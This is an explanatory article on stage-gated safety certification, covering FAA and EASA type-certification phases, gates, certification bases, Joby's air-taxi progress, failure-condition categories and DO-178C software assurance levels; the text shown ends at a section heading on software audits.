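# Stage-gated certification of safety-critical systems and its application to AI

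## What a certification gate is

Certification is the process by which a public authority decides whether a product is safe enough to use. For aircraft, nuclear reactors, medicines and other products whose failures can kill, authorities usually make a series of decisions from early design into service, rather than relying on a single examination at the end. Each decision determines whether work may move to the next step. Engineers call such a process stage-gated. Civil aviation has a mature version, documented in great detail. Aviation authorities are now working out how to apply it to machine-learned components, and others have proposed a similar process for the most capable general-purpose AI models.

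The maker of a hazardous product knows more about it than anyone else. Its engineers chose the materials, ran the early tests and remember which results worried them, while the certifying authority sees only what the maker hands over and what its own inspectors find. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies civil aircraft. According to the FAA's *Type Certification* (2023), the order its staff follow, heavy workloads limit their involvement to "a small fraction of the whole". The agency therefore has to get much of its information from the maker, and has had to insist on getting it. The FAA's *Submittal and Disclosure of Safety Critical Information* (2026), a notice issued in March of that year, concerns what firms must disclose when they seek approval for transport-category aeroplanes, the class that includes airliners.

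An authority's limited knowledge matters more when mistakes are hard to correct. With most household goods, the authority can let firms sell first, then order recalls and damages if something goes wrong. But a plane crash cannot be undone, so the authority has to judge an aircraft before passengers board it, using tests and analysis, with little or no experience of the aircraft in service.

Certification involves several decisions rather than one mostly because problems are expensive to fix when they are found late. If a manufacturer and the FAA discover only after the prototype has flown that they had different rules in mind, the manufacturer may have to redesign the aircraft and repeat its tests. The FAA lists these costs, along with delay, among the risks a firm takes when it proceeds before the requirements are complete. A refusal is also easier to give and to accept before the firm has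 spent most of its money.

### The parts of a gate

A phase is a stretch of a certification project with its own work and its own documents. A gate is a decision, based on stated evidence, that allows the next step, allows it with conditions, or bars it. The applicant is the organisation that seeks approval and must show that its product meets the rules. The authority is the public body that finds whether the applicant has done so and grants or withholds approval. It often delegates some of those findings to approved people or units, many of them on the applicant's payroll.

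A certification gate has the same five parts in every industry: entry conditions, a body of evidence, a person or board with the power to decide, a criterion for the decision, and a set of possible outcomes. The applicant must meet the entry conditions before anyone will consider the case. The possible outcomes nearly always include more than yes and no.

One certification gate is the point at which an aircraft project moves from planning to testing. The entry condition is a complete certification plan, the agreed document that assigns tests, analyses, responsibilities and dates to each requirement. The plan is also the main evidence. On a large project, the decision belongs to a Type Certification Board, a team of FAA managers chaired by the head of the local certification office or a representative. The FAA's criterion is whether the results would show that the aircraft meets the rules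 if the applicant carried out the plan successfully. The project can pass this gate before anyone believes the aircraft is safe, as long as those deciding believe the planned tests would show whether it is.

If the answer is yes, the project passes. If parts of the plan are still unclear, the board can send them to smaller meetings on particular systems, and the gate stays open until those meetings finish.

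FAA practice supplies a real case of each outcome:

- A pass, in its fullest form, is the type certificate, the official approval of an aircraft, engine or propeller design.
- A pass with conditions can take the form of a provisional type certificate. The FAA may issue one, limited in time and in permitted operations, when the applicant has completed the necessary tests and analyses but the agency has not finished its own findings. At an earlier stage, both sides may agree to go on with the requirements incomplete, provided that they accept the risks and commit themselves to resolving what is open.
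- A hold may be as mild as a follow-up meeting. It may also be a discontinuance letter, by which the board halts official inspections or tests, cites the rules at issue and asks the applicant to write back when it has corrected the cause.
- A rejection can come as early as the application. The FAA tells its staff to reject one if the accompanying plan leaves them unsure that the applicant understands the size of the job.

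Rejection at that point may not be final, since the same instruction requires staff to consider inviting the applicant back for another briefing. Another outcome falls between a condition and a hold. When FAA testers find that an item breaks a rule but see no need to stop, they notify the applicant in writing and continue testing. The applicant must resolve every such item before it can receive the certificate.

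### The five phases of FAA type certification

The FAA divides a project into five phases. The table lists the main output of each phase and shows where the same work falls in the seven steps of *How it Works* (April 2026), the FAA's public account. The certification basis, which appears in several rows, is the list of requirements that a particular product must meet.

| Phase | Main output | Place in the seven-step account |
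|---|---|---|
| Conceptual design | A preliminary certification basis, and a plan for settling critical issues | Standards (the first briefing) |
| Requirements definition | A formal application, and agreement on the proposed certification basis | Standards (the application) and Airplane Definition |
| Compliance planning | An accepted certification plan, with a schedule and a compliance checklist | Detail Definition |
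| Implementation | Test reports, findings of compliance and the type certificate | Test and Certification |
| Post-certification | A compliance summary, an inspection report and approved maintenance instructions | No step of its own |

Two of the seven steps, Build and Production, are missing from the right-hand column because they concern the approval of the factory, while the five phases describe the approval of the design. During Build, the FAA audits the manufacturer's quality system and tells the manufacturer where the gaps are. At Production, it issues the production certificate, which authorises the manufacturer to make the approved design in quantity. The two approvals run in parallel, and a manufacturer may apply for both certificates on the same day, but it cannot receive the production certificate until it has the design certificate.

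The public account also ends earlier, when the FAA has issued both certificates, while the five-phase version continues through closing the project and keeping the aircraft safe in service. Among smaller differences, the public account places the type inspection report, which documents the official inspections and flight tests, in the Test step, while the FAA's order places it in post-certification.

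This does not mean that the FAA changed its procedure in 2026. The number of phases has changed before. *The FAA and Industry Guide to Product Certification*, which the agency writes with trade associations, once had six, and the first was signing a general agreement on how the FAA and a company would work together. The 2004 edition took that agreement out of the sequence because it governs every project a company brings, which left five phases. The count depends on how the writer divides the process, but someone still has to settle the requirements, agree on the plan, witness the tests and sign the certificate.

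The process is less orderly than it looks in the table. In the guide's third edition, the FAA and the industry bodies warn that activities may occur at different times in different projects, and that they do not try to align the phases. In the order, the FAA suggests thinking of a project as many separate certification items, each going through the model on its own schedule. Landing gear may be on a test rig while engineers have not yet agreed on the plan for a piece of software. A gate in the middle of a project may therefore apply to one system at a time, and only the last gate, when the FAA decides on the type certificate, covers the whole aircraft.

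### Legal force and planning milestones

The guide, which the FAA co-wrote, uses "gate" more loosely than the definition above. It describes gates as "pre-defined critical program milestones", which covers many of the dates in a project schedule. Some of these milestones legally bind the applicant, while others keep the work organized. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens to a firm that carries on without the decision.

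At some points, an applicant cannot lawfully proceed without approval. With certain exceptions, it must hold an experimental airworthiness certificate before it flies a test aircraft, even for research. It also needs a design approval and a production approval before it manufactures the product. Under federal regulations, an applicant is entitled to a type certificate when it has shown that the design complies with the rules and the FAA has found that the design complies and has no unsafe feature. This entitlement matters as much as the conditions, because an authority that must grant approval once the applicant meets stated conditions cannot delay a product merely because its officials feel uneasy.

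The Type Inspection Authorization (TIA) is the document by which the FAA authorises official inspections and flight tests for certification credit. An applicant with an experimental certificate may already be flying when the FAA issues the TIA, but official FAA flight testing starts only then. An applicant that flies earlier therefore risks those flights not counting towards certification.

Most of the meetings between phases are less binding. The 2004 edition of the guide calls the outputs of each phase prerequisites for the next "unless otherwise mutually agreed by the FAA and the Applicant". It also has the two project managers fill in a checklist together at the end of each phase, to see whether the phase met its objectives and to improve the process. Because the FAA and the applicant can agree to waive the prerequisites, these are a planning device, though possibly a very good one. A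 firm that ignores them risks delay and rework but breaks no law.

Some gates fall between these and bind the authority's own staff. The FAA wrote its order mainly for internal use, and an employee who departs from it must justify and document the departure and get a supervisor's agreement. Under the order, the applicant has to complete its certification plan before the implementation phase begins, and the FAA team should not approve test plans or witness tests until it finds the plan agreeable. No regulation forbids the applicant to keep working in the meantime, but the FAA will not witness its tests, which for most purposes stops the project as effectively as a prohibition would.

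The distinction shows in how much the FAA lets people skip. On less demanding projects, staff may combine events, hold them informally or leave them out, and the FAA says its model explains the process but does not dictate how a project should flow. The one firm exception is that if a project needs an official flight test, nobody may omit any of the steps for issuing and closing the TIA. The FAA also tries to prevent planned dates from being treated as promises of approval. Staff who sign a joint project plan may not make commitments that redefine who is eligible for a certificate, and the order gives a fixed certification date as an example.

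### What a second gate adds

A calculation with hypothetical figures shows why an authority might want more than one gate and what it gives up by adding more. Suppose 100 designs come up for approval and 10 are unsafe. Reviewers at a gate stop 80% of the unsafe designs and mistakenly stop 5% of the safe ones.

After one gate, 2 of the 10 unsafe designs remain, together with 85.5 of the 90 safe ones. So 87.5 designs pass and 2.3% of them are unsafe, down from 10% at the start. Now add a second gate with the same error rates, whose mistakes are independent of those at the first. It leaves 0.4 unsafe designs among about 81.6, or 0.5%. More generally, let *p* be the share of designs that are unsafe at the start, *m* the share of unsafe designs that each gate misses and *f* the share of safe designs that it wrongly stops. After *n* independent gates, the unsafe share of what has passed is

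*p m*ⁿ / [*p m*ⁿ + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)ⁿ].

Gates also hold back safe designs. One gate holds back 4.5 of them, and two hold back nearly 8.8. The second gate catches a further 1.6 unsafe designs but holds back about 4.3 more safe ones, and a third would catch only 0.3 more unsafe designs while holding back another 4.1 safe ones. Whether another gate is worth adding depends on how bad an unsafe design would be, and for an airliner several may well be worth adding. Adding gates also causes months of delay.

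All of this depends on the gates being independent, meaning that the second reviewers are as likely to catch an unsafe design that passed the first gate as any other unsafe design. That condition is hard to meet, because whatever let the two unsafe designs through the first gate may also affect the second. If the cause was flawed test data and the second reviewers use the same data, they will pass both designs, and the second gate will add nothing. It may even do slight harm. If the second reviewers also reject 5% of the remaining safe designs on unrelated grounds, the unsafe share of the designs that pass rises from 2.3% to 2.4%. If flawed data explains only one of the two misses, and the second reviewers have the usual chance of catching the other, an average of 1.2 unsafe designs remain, or about 1.5% of those that pass, which is three times the figure for independent gates.

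The arithmetic does not apply directly to the FAA's process, because each gate checks something different, such as which rules apply, whether the plan is adequate, or whether the test results are good enough. Later gates also rely on the output of earlier ones, so they can share errors. The FAA takes some steps to reduce this dependence. Its inspectors check that a test article matches the drawings before official tests begin, and its pilots repeat some of the applicant's flight tests to check the applicant's data. Omissions from the certification basis are harder to catch. If a hazard is missing from that list at the start, every later reviewer can work carefully and still find full compliance with an incomplete list. The FAA can refuse such an aircraft because it must separately find that the design has no unsafe feature, but somebody still has to notice the hazard, and by then the people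 best placed to do so have spent years working from the list.

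## Agreeing the rules and the plan before testing

The FAA and the applicant have to agree on which requirements the product must meet, and how the applicant will show that it does, before the FAA watches an official test. Reaching this agreement takes up the first three phases of a project. Much of the work is correspondence and meetings, and it can last years for a new kind of aircraft.

### From the first briefing to a formal project

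A firm that is new to certification starts with an orientation, which may be just a phone call. An FAA project manager explains the process and gauges how well the firm understands it. The familiarisation briefing comes once the firm has committed to bringing the product to market. Its engineers describe the design, the kind of flying they expect it to do, their main suppliers and their schedule. They also explain how much they plan to rely on designees, people outside the agency whom the FAA has appointed to act for it. The FAA tells its staff to pay special attention to novel features at this briefing and to start planning how many people the project will need. Staff will answer the firm's questions at this stage, but the firm gets full access to them only after it applies.

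Anyone may apply for certification. An application for an aircraft consists of a form, a three-view drawing, whatever basic data the applicant has and a certification plan, which will still have gaps if the project is complex. The local certification office gives the project a number and a manager. The manager then sends an electronic project notification to other parts of the agency, including the certification policy division. They comment and state how closely they want to be involved. Without the notification, a local office could settle a novel question on its own and reach a different answer from the last office that faced it.

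The preliminary type certification board is the first formal meeting. FAA managers and the applicant review the design, list its novel features and decide whether the project is mature enough to start defining its requirements. Small projects have no board, so the working team does this instead.

| Step | Who prepares it | Who accepts it | What waits for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarisation briefing | Applicant | Nobody: the FAA listens and asks questions | Nothing formal |
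| Application, with a first certification plan | Applicant | Local certification office | Full access to FAA staff |
| Project notification | FAA project manager | Other FAA divisions comment | Those divisions' choice of how far to take part |
| Preliminary board meeting | FAA managers | FAA and applicant together | Work on defining the requirements |
| Certification basis | Applicant proposes it, FAA establishes it | Applicant agrees to it | Compliance planning, unless both sides accept the risk of going on |
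| Completed certification plan | Applicant | FAA team or board | FAA approval of test plans and attendance at tests |

### How the certification basis takes shape

The certification basis starts from the regulations in force on the day of the application. For a transport-category aeroplane, these include a minimum climb gradient after an engine fails on take-off. Under 14 CFR 25.111, once a two-engine aeroplane is 400 feet above the take-off surface, it must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2%, or 12 metres of height for every kilometre flown. The minimum is 1.5% for a three-engine aeroplane and 1.7% for a four-engine one.

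An application fixes the applicable regulations only for a limited time, so that a firm cannot apply early to lock in lenient rules and then spend fifteen years on the design. Under 14 CFR 21.17, an application lasts five years for a transport-category aircraft and three years for other products, unless the applicant shows when applying that it needs longer and the FAA agrees. If the time runs out, the applicant can file a new application under the rules then in force or ask for an extension. With an extension, it chooses a new reference date, which may precede the certificate by no more than the original time limit. Suppose a firm applies for an airliner in January 2020 and receives its certificate in July 2026. Its reference date can be no earlier than July 2021, five years before the certificate, so the aircraft must also meet any relevant amendment that took effect in the eighteen months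 after the application.

Few new aircraft fit the published regulations exactly. The FAA writes a special condition when a design has a novel or unusual feature and the existing standards are inadequate or inappropriate for it. The FAA judges novelty against the regulations, so a technology may need a special condition even after years of use. In the 1980s, this was true of composites used for the main structure of small aeroplanes. In 1993 the FAA added composite standards to the regulations for these aeroplanes, so special conditions were no longer appropriate.

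The FAA issues a special condition through a small rulemaking. The local office drafts it with the applicant. The policy division and the agency's lawyers review it, and the FAA normally publishes it for public comment before making it final. Staff have to explain why the existing standard is inadequate and confirm that the new one keeps the level of safety that the regulations already set. They may not use a special condition to tighten the rules for an ordinary design. The procedure applies even when an applicant offers to comply voluntarily, because the FAA wants the certification basis to record exactly which rules apply.

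When a regulation covers a feature but the design cannot comply with it to the letter, the FAA can make an equivalent safety finding if other features of the design compensate. It does not take public comment on the finding, but it publishes a memorandum explaining its reasons. An exemption releases the applicant from a requirement altogether. The applicant must petition for it, and the public can usually comment. The FAA must find that the exemption benefits the public as a whole and either does not harm safety or provides a level of safety at least equal to the rule's. The FAA prefers an equivalent safety finding where the applicant's case supports one, because it is generally quicker.

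Staff work out most of these adjustments in issue papers, each tracking one significant question until the FAA resolves it. The project manager collects the papers in an issues book for the board, the project team and the applicant. Issue papers may contain commercial secrets, so outsiders can read the finished certification basis but often can't read the discussion that produced it.

Once both sides have agreed on the basis, the FAA promises not to impose new policy on the project unless the design has an unsafe feature that the FAA has already forced other projects to correct.

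### Older requirements for derivative aircraft

Many projects alter an aircraft that already has a certificate. Under the changed product rule, 14 CFR 21.101, the altered aircraft must generally meet the regulations in force when the manufacturer applies for the change, but the exceptions are broad. If the FAA finds that the change is not significant, the manufacturer may use older requirements. Even if the change is significant, older requirements may still apply to parts of the aircraft that the change does not affect, and to affected parts where the newer requirements would be impractical or add little to safety.

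The FAA considers a change "significant" if it alters the general configuration, the principles of construction or the assumptions behind the original certification. Moving the engines from the wings to the fuselage would be significant, but fitting a different engine in the same place usually would not. If a change is so extensive that the FAA would have to investigate almost the whole aircraft again, the manufacturer needs a new type certificate.

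The exceptions are sound because, if every alteration brought the whole aircraft under current regulations, manufacturers would leave old equipment in place even when the replacement was safer. But a series of modest changes can also keep several generations of an aircraft under the requirements for an early design. This happened with the 737 MAX, which Boeing certified as a change to an aircraft that the FAA had first approved in 1967. To limit this, the FAA must judge each change together with all relevant earlier changes. How well that works depends on officials' judgement, since no formula determines when twenty small changes add up to a significant one.

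### Means of compliance and the certification plan

A requirement such as the 1.2% climb gradient sets what the aircraft must achieve, but not how to show that it does. Applicants can't fly every combination of weight, temperature and airport altitude, so they measure the climb in some conditions and calculate it for the rest. The means of compliance, which is the agreed way of showing that a requirement is met, covers which conditions to test and how to calculate the others.

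In January 2026 the FAA accepted the means of compliance for Archer Aviation's electric air taxi. According to Gulf News' *Joby, Archer ramp up air taxi certification, production drive* (2026), Archer could then carry out the exact tests and demonstrations that the FAA would accept as evidence. The FAA did not yet know whether the aircraft would pass them.

The certification plan brings these choices together. The FAA's *Enhanced Project Specific Certification Plan (ePSCP) Guide* (2021), which the agency wrote with industry, sorts means of compliance into engineering tests, ground and flight tests, analysis, design review and inspection. A checklist covers each applicable requirement. The plan also identifies the articles the applicant will test, the documents it will submit and the designees it wants to use. The applicant can usually describe methods from the FAA's published guidance briefly,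 but needs to give more detail on unfamiliar ones.

The applicant writes and signs the plan, and the FAA concurs with it. By concurring, the FAA commits staff to the project, but it states that this does not oblige it to approve the product. If the applicant later changes the scope, the schedule or a means of compliance, it must revise the plan and ask the FAA to concur again. At the end of the project, a summary records any departures from the plan that the two sides have not already documented.

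During this phase, the FAA also decides which findings it will make itself. It always reserves special conditions, equivalent safety findings and issue papers, along with any decision critical to safety. It can delegate the rest to designees. FAA managers sort findings into those they will make, those they may review and those they will accept without further review. They tell the applicant which findings the FAA has reserved, but not which delegated findings they will accept without further review.

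### EASA's phases and its level of involvement

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) divides the same work into four phases. In the first, the applicant familiarises EASA with the design and EASA sets the certification basis, which the FAA spreads over conceptual design and requirements definition. In the second, they agree on a certification programme, the European counterpart of the certification plan. The applicant demonstrates compliance in the third phase, and in the fourth EASA closes the technical work and issues the certificate.

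EASA has a more formal method for deciding how much evidence to check. Under the EU's Part 21 regulation, the applicant splits its programme into groups of related compliance activities and assesses the risk of each, based on how likely it is that a failure to comply would go unnoticed and how much harm such a failure could do. The likelihood depends on how novel and complex the work is and on the applicant's record in that field, while the harm depends on how critical the part is. The applicant uses this assessment to propose a level of involvement for EASA, and EASA makes the decision.

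EASA's guidance combines the two judgements into four risk classes. In the lowest, EASA accepts the applicant's declaration without checking the evidence behind it. In the highest, its specialists review much of the data and attend tests. An experienced manufacturer's conventional cabin door might need little attention from EASA, while a newcomer's flight-control system with an untried architecture would need a great deal.

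The FAA weighs similar factors, including its confidence in the applicant, but the two agencies differ in what they disclose. EASA tells the applicant its level of involvement and updates that level if the risk changes, which makes the project easier to plan. The FAA treats its review of delegated findings as an internal staffing matter, and it may begin to review a finding it had meant to accept if it discovers poor work elsewhere. An applicant that cannot predict which findings the FAA will read has a reason to prepare all of them carefully. A weakness of both methods is that the authority decides what to review partly from what the applicant has told it about novelty and risk.

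### Fixing the criterion before the result

Suppose a two-engine prototype climbs at 1.1%. After years of work on it, the firm's engineers will be able to think of reasons why 1.1% is enough, and FAA officials who have worked beside them may be inclined to agree. An official who distrusts the aircraft for some other reason might ask for 1.3%. Because the required figure is already in the certification basis, none of them has much room to argue, and the firm has to find more thrust, reduce drag or accept a lower maximum weight.

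The FAA and the firm also need to agree the means of compliance in advance, because an unsafe component is more likely to pass if the firm can choose which test counts after seeing the results. Suppose an unsafe component has a 5% chance of passing each of five independent tests. If the FAA and the firm choose one test beforehand, the component passes 5% of the time. If the firm can run all five and then choose, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, even if nobody falsifies a result.

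Late disagreements are also expensive. Both the regulator and the companies it regulates have an interest in avoiding them, which may be why the FAA and the industry associations, in the guide they wrote together, urge early involvement.

Nobody fully understands a novel aircraft at the start, so a test may reveal behaviour that no one considered when drafting the requirements. The FAA can then change a special condition or add a new one during design and testing, using the same procedure as for the original. It may expedite urgent cases and, in limited circumstances, can dispense with public comment. The applicant has to revise its plan and may have to redesign the part or repeat tests that it ran against the old criterion.

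Applicants bear much of the cost when a novel feature is discovered late, so they have a reason to point it out early. But they also have a reason to describe a new feature as familiar, because familiar features need no special condition. The FAA's early briefings help when an applicant is open about what is new, but when an applicant presents a new feature as familiar, they help only if someone at the agency knows enough to ask the right question.

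A regulator can change a criterion mid-project without defeating the purpose of setting it in advance, provided that new knowledge about the hazard prompted the change and the applicant must meet the new criterion with fresh evidence. Lowering a threshold because the aircraft missed it would defeat that purpose. The regulator must justify a special condition in writing, and usually in public, which makes it easier to tell which kind of change it has made.

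### Joby's electric air taxi

Joby Aviation, a Californian company, is developing an electric aircraft with six rotors that carries a pilot and four passengers. It takes off vertically and then flies on its wing. The FAA calls this type of aircraft powered-lift. The regulations have long had separate standards for aeroplanes and helicopters, and neither set fits powered-lift aircraft well.

Joby and the FAA agreed on a first certification basis in 2020, which combined the regulations for small aeroplanes with special conditions. In 2022 the FAA decided to treat such aircraft as a special class instead. Under 14 CFR 21.17(b), it can write a complete set of criteria for an aircraft that has no suitable standards, as long as the criteria provide an equivalent level of safety. It published final criteria for Joby's model in March 2024, after public comment. In 2019 EASA had instead issued one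 special condition for small vertical take-off aircraft as a group. A common standard lets later applicants know the rules before they design anything, whereas criteria for a single model can fit its design more closely.

Joby reports its progress in five stages: certification basis, means of compliance, certification plans, testing and analysis, and "show and verify". News reports often call these the FAA's five stages, so they are easily confused with the five phases in the FAA's order. Joby's first three stages roughly cover the FAA's requirements definition and compliance planning phases, and its last two fall within the implementation phase. The FAA's fifth phase begins after the type certificate is issued, which is when Joby's fifth stage ends.

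As of 30 October 2026, Joby counted its first three stages as complete, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* (2026). It put its own share of the fourth stage at 83% and the FAA's at 78%. At the end of February, the figures were 80% and 73%, according to Barchart's investor article *As Joby Aviation Approaches FAA Certification* (2026). Joby's share had therefore risen three points in eight months and the FAA's five, after Joby reported an 18-point rise in the FAA's share for the last quarter of 2025. Joby had also started the fifth stage before finishing the fourth. Webull's investor article *Joby Aviation Clears a Key Regulatory Hurdle* put the fifth stage at 20% for Joby and 10% for the FAA on 31 July.

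Joby reported all of these percentages, including those for the FAA's work, and none of them is an FAA finding that the aircraft complies. They may be a fair count of documents and tests, but they are a poor guide to dates because the last items may be the hardest. At the pace of those eight months, Joby would need almost four more years to finish its share of the fourth stage, which nobody involved seems to expect.

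Joby's forecasts for official flight testing give a better sense of the uncertainty. In August 2025, the company expected its own pilots to fly the first aircraft built for those tests before the end of the year, with FAA pilots following shortly afterwards (Joby Aviation, *Joby's First Conforming Aircraft Heads to Final Assembly*, 2025). When it announced that aircraft's flight testing in March 2026, it expected the FAA's pilots "later this year" (Joby Aviation, *Joby's First FAA-Conforming Aircraft Takes Flight*, 2026). In July, there was still "a finite amount of work" to complete first (Aviation Week, *Joby 'On Track' For Commercial Flights By Year-End*, 2026).

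By November the date had moved again. Ryan (2026), in *Joby, Archer Push Initial Passenger Operations to 2027*, reported that Joby expected to train FAA pilots and run more of its own flight tests in the first half of 2027, both of which had to come before flight testing under the Type Inspection Authorization. Joby's chief executive told investors that month that the company had completed a wide range of testing "for credit" with the FAA. The two statements are compatible if he meant tests of components and systems, which can earn credit before official flight testing starts.

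Joby may carry passengers before it has a type certificate, through a federal pilot programme for electric air taxis. It now expects its first commercial flights under that programme in 2027. Ryan reported that the company says those flights depend on substantial progress in official flight testing, and that routine commercial service would still require the certificate. Joby has given no date for receiving it.

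## Setting how much proof a design needs

A certification plan names the evidence for each requirement, but someone must also decide how strong that evidence has to be. An applicant can't study every part of an airliner as closely as its flight controls, and would gain little from studying the reading lights that closely. Aviation authorities therefore require stronger evidence where a failure could do more harm.

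The main regulation for large aeroplanes is 14 CFR 25.1309, which covers most onboard systems and equipment. The FAA revised it in 2024. The FAA's accompanying advisory circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply, in which the applicant lists the aeroplane's failure conditions, such as the loss of all cockpit displays, and sorts them into five categories by their effects.

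| Category | Typical effects | Highest permitted probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, or slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margins, an overloaded crew, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
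| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aeroplane | About 1 in a billion |

More severe failure conditions also need more analysis. For a minor condition, the applicant can usually review the design and installation without calculating a probability. For a major one, it may be enough to show that similar equipment has a good record on other aeroplanes. Hazardous and catastrophic conditions normally need a detailed safety analysis, which combines engineering judgement with calculation.

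### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure for catastrophic failures goes back to Concorde. According to the FAA, British regulators in the 1960s put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that system faults caused a tenth of them. They therefore wanted system faults to cause fewer than one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Adding up the probability of every hazard proved impractical, so they assumed that an aeroplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit equally among them, which gave each a limit of one per billion flight hours.

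Even this figure leaves a large fleet with a substantial risk of catastrophe. If 5,000 airliners each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they accumulate 450 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit would have about a 36% chance of occurring at least once in that time. If 100 conditions were all at the limit, the fleet could expect about 45 catastrophes. The wording of the official definition is much stricter than the number, since it requires a catastrophic failure condition to be so unlikely that nobody expects it to occur in the life of the whole fleet.

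The FAA treats the numbers as aids to judgement and says they are not goals for accident rates. Data on component failures are imprecise, so a calculated probability of three in a billion may still count as "on the order of" one in a billion. But a calculated probability below the limit is not enough if experience shows that the failure can happen.

### The ban on single catastrophic failures

The applicant must assume that any single component of an aeroplane can fail during any flight, however reliable it is, and show that the failure would not cause a catastrophe. The FAA makes an exception for failures so physically implausible that any experienced engineer would dismiss them, but it does not let the applicant use probabilities to argue for that exception.

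This rule protects against errors in the calculations. Multiplying two failure rates of one in 100,000 gives one in 10 billion, but that figure is correct only if the failures are independent. Two computers that share a power supply can fail together far more often than that. The FAA therefore counts any set of failures as a single failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent. Engineers look for shared causes by checking what equipment sits close together, what a fire or burst tyre could damage, and whether the same design mistake could affect both channels.

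A backup can also fail unnoticed, months before anyone needs it. When the FAA revised 25.1309 in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), it acknowledged that its earlier regulations did not prevent it from certifying an aeroplane with a hidden failure that could be catastrophic if combined with one more failure. The new rule requires applicants to eliminate such hidden failures where practical and to limit the remaining ones. It also brings the American requirements closer to those of EASA, which adopted consistent criteria for these assessments in 2020.

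### From hazards to development assurance levels

Failure rates work well for parts that wear out or break at random, because engineers can collect data on how often they fail. Software instead fails when an input exposes a mistake that was there from the start. Every copy contains the same mistake, so running the same program on two computers may give no protection against it.

Engineers can check simple equipment for mistakes by testing every state it can be in. A modern flight-control system has too many states for this, and engineers may not be able to list them all. In such cases the FAA accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in the requirements, the design and the finished product. The severity of a possible failure determines how rigorous this work must be.

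The development assurance level (DAL) expresses that rigour on a scale from A to E. A function whose failure could be catastrophic starts at Level A, while hazardous, major and minor failures correspond to B, C and D. Level E is for functions with no effect on safety. Engineers assign the levels through a functional hazard assessment, in which they consider what would happen if each of the aeroplane's functions stopped or malfunctioned. They begin the assessment before they have settled how to build the systems, and update it as the design develops.

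Two industry documents from the standards body SAE International set out the usual method. *ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023) covers the development process, and ARP4761A covers the safety analyses. FAA recognition has lagged behind the new editions. The FAA's *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2011) recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A, as an acceptable method, and Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a vendor's guide, says that edition is still the recognised baseline. But in its 2024 circular, the FAA tells readers to use the latest version of the industry documents listed there, so an applicant would do well to settle which edition to use in its certification plan.

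### Automatic pitch trim, from hazard to software

Automatic pitch trim moves the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, so that neither the pilot nor the autopilot has to hold a steady force on the controls. The classifications and figures below are hypothetical because the real ones depend on the aeroplane.

If the trim stops and a warning light comes on, the pilots can trim by hand, so the engineers might call the failure minor. If it stops without warning while the autopilot is flying, the nose may pitch suddenly when the autopilot disconnects, which could be major. In a runaway, the system keeps driving the stabiliser nose-down until the pilots can no longer raise the nose, which would be catastrophic.

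The applicant might argue that a runaway is only major, since the pilots would notice it and switch off the motor. The FAA allows credit for such an action if the crew can recognise the failure and respond in time without exceptional skill or strength. The applicant must also consider what happens if they respond late or not at all. The FAA does not think anyone can usefully calculate the probability of pilot error, so in the analysis the pilots either deal with the failure or they don't. An early judgement about pilots can therefore change the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10,000, from one in a billion to one in 100,000. Boeing relied on such a judgement for MCAS, the automatic trim function involved in two 737 MAX crashes.

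Suppose the applicant doesn't rely on the pilots to counter a runaway. The function is then Level A, and no single failure may cause one. The engineers use one computer to command the motor and a separate monitor to cut the motor's power if the stabiliser moves when it shouldn't, so a runaway requires both to fail.

If the command computer's hardware causes a runaway once in 100,000 hours, the chance that the monitor has already failed silently must be no more than one in 10,000, so that the two coincide at most once in a billion hours. A monitor that fails silently once in a million hours would meet this limit if somebody checked it every 100 hours, and a self-test at the start of each day would lower the chance further.

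The two computers also need software levels. Under SAE's guidelines, when it takes two independent errors to cause a catastrophe, the applicant may develop one item at Level A and the other at no lower than Level C, or both at Level B. The applicant might choose Level A for the monitor, which is simple and so easier to examine closely, and Level C for the more complicated command computer. This is legitimate only if the same mistake is unlikely to appear in both. If both computers ran the same program, the applicant would have to develop it at Level A.

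### What each level demands of software

The software standard is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA published in December 2011. According to Holloway's *Making the Implicit Explicit*, complying with its predecessor had been the main way to get airliner software approved for about two decades. DO-178C sets objectives for the developer's plans, requirements, code, tests and records. At higher levels, more objectives apply and more of them need independence, which means that someone other than the author checks the work. That person may be a colleague at the same company.

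The counts in this table come from Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools. Other published counts give slightly lower figures for independence.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | With independence | Code that the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 33 | Every condition, shown to affect its decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 21 | Both outcomes of every decision |
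| C | Major | 62 | 8 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 5 | No set amount |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No set amount |

Many objectives concern tracing. The developer must be able to trace each requirement to the code that implements it, and each line of code to the requirement that explains it. Gariel, Shimanuki and colleagues (2023) point out in *Framework for Certification of AI-Based Systems* that this breaks down for neural networks, whose behaviour depends on learned parameters.

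The last column of the table describes structural coverage, which measures how much of the code the tests exercise. Suppose the trim monitor is meant to cut the power if the stabiliser is moving, nobody has commanded the movement, and it has lasted more than half a second. The programmer mistakenly writes the second condition so that it is always true, so the monitor will cut the power even when the pilot is trimming normally.

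For Level C, one test in which all three conditions hold is enough to run the statement that cuts the power, and the monitor passes it. Level B also needs a test in which the monitor leaves the power on. The engineers might use a stationary stabiliser, and the monitor would pass again. Level A requires them to show that each condition can change the result by itself, so they must run a test in which the stabiliser has been moving for long enough, but at the pilot's command. The monitor wrongly cuts the power in this test, and the engineers find the mistake.

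Engineers call the Level A criterion modified condition/decision coverage. It needs at least one more test than there are conditions, so three conditions take at least four tests and 20 take at least 21. Trying every combination of 20 conditions would take more than a million. But coverage measures only the code that exists. If nobody thought to require the monitor to handle a faulty position sensor, that code will be missing, and the tests can reach full coverage without anyone noticing.

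### The four software audits

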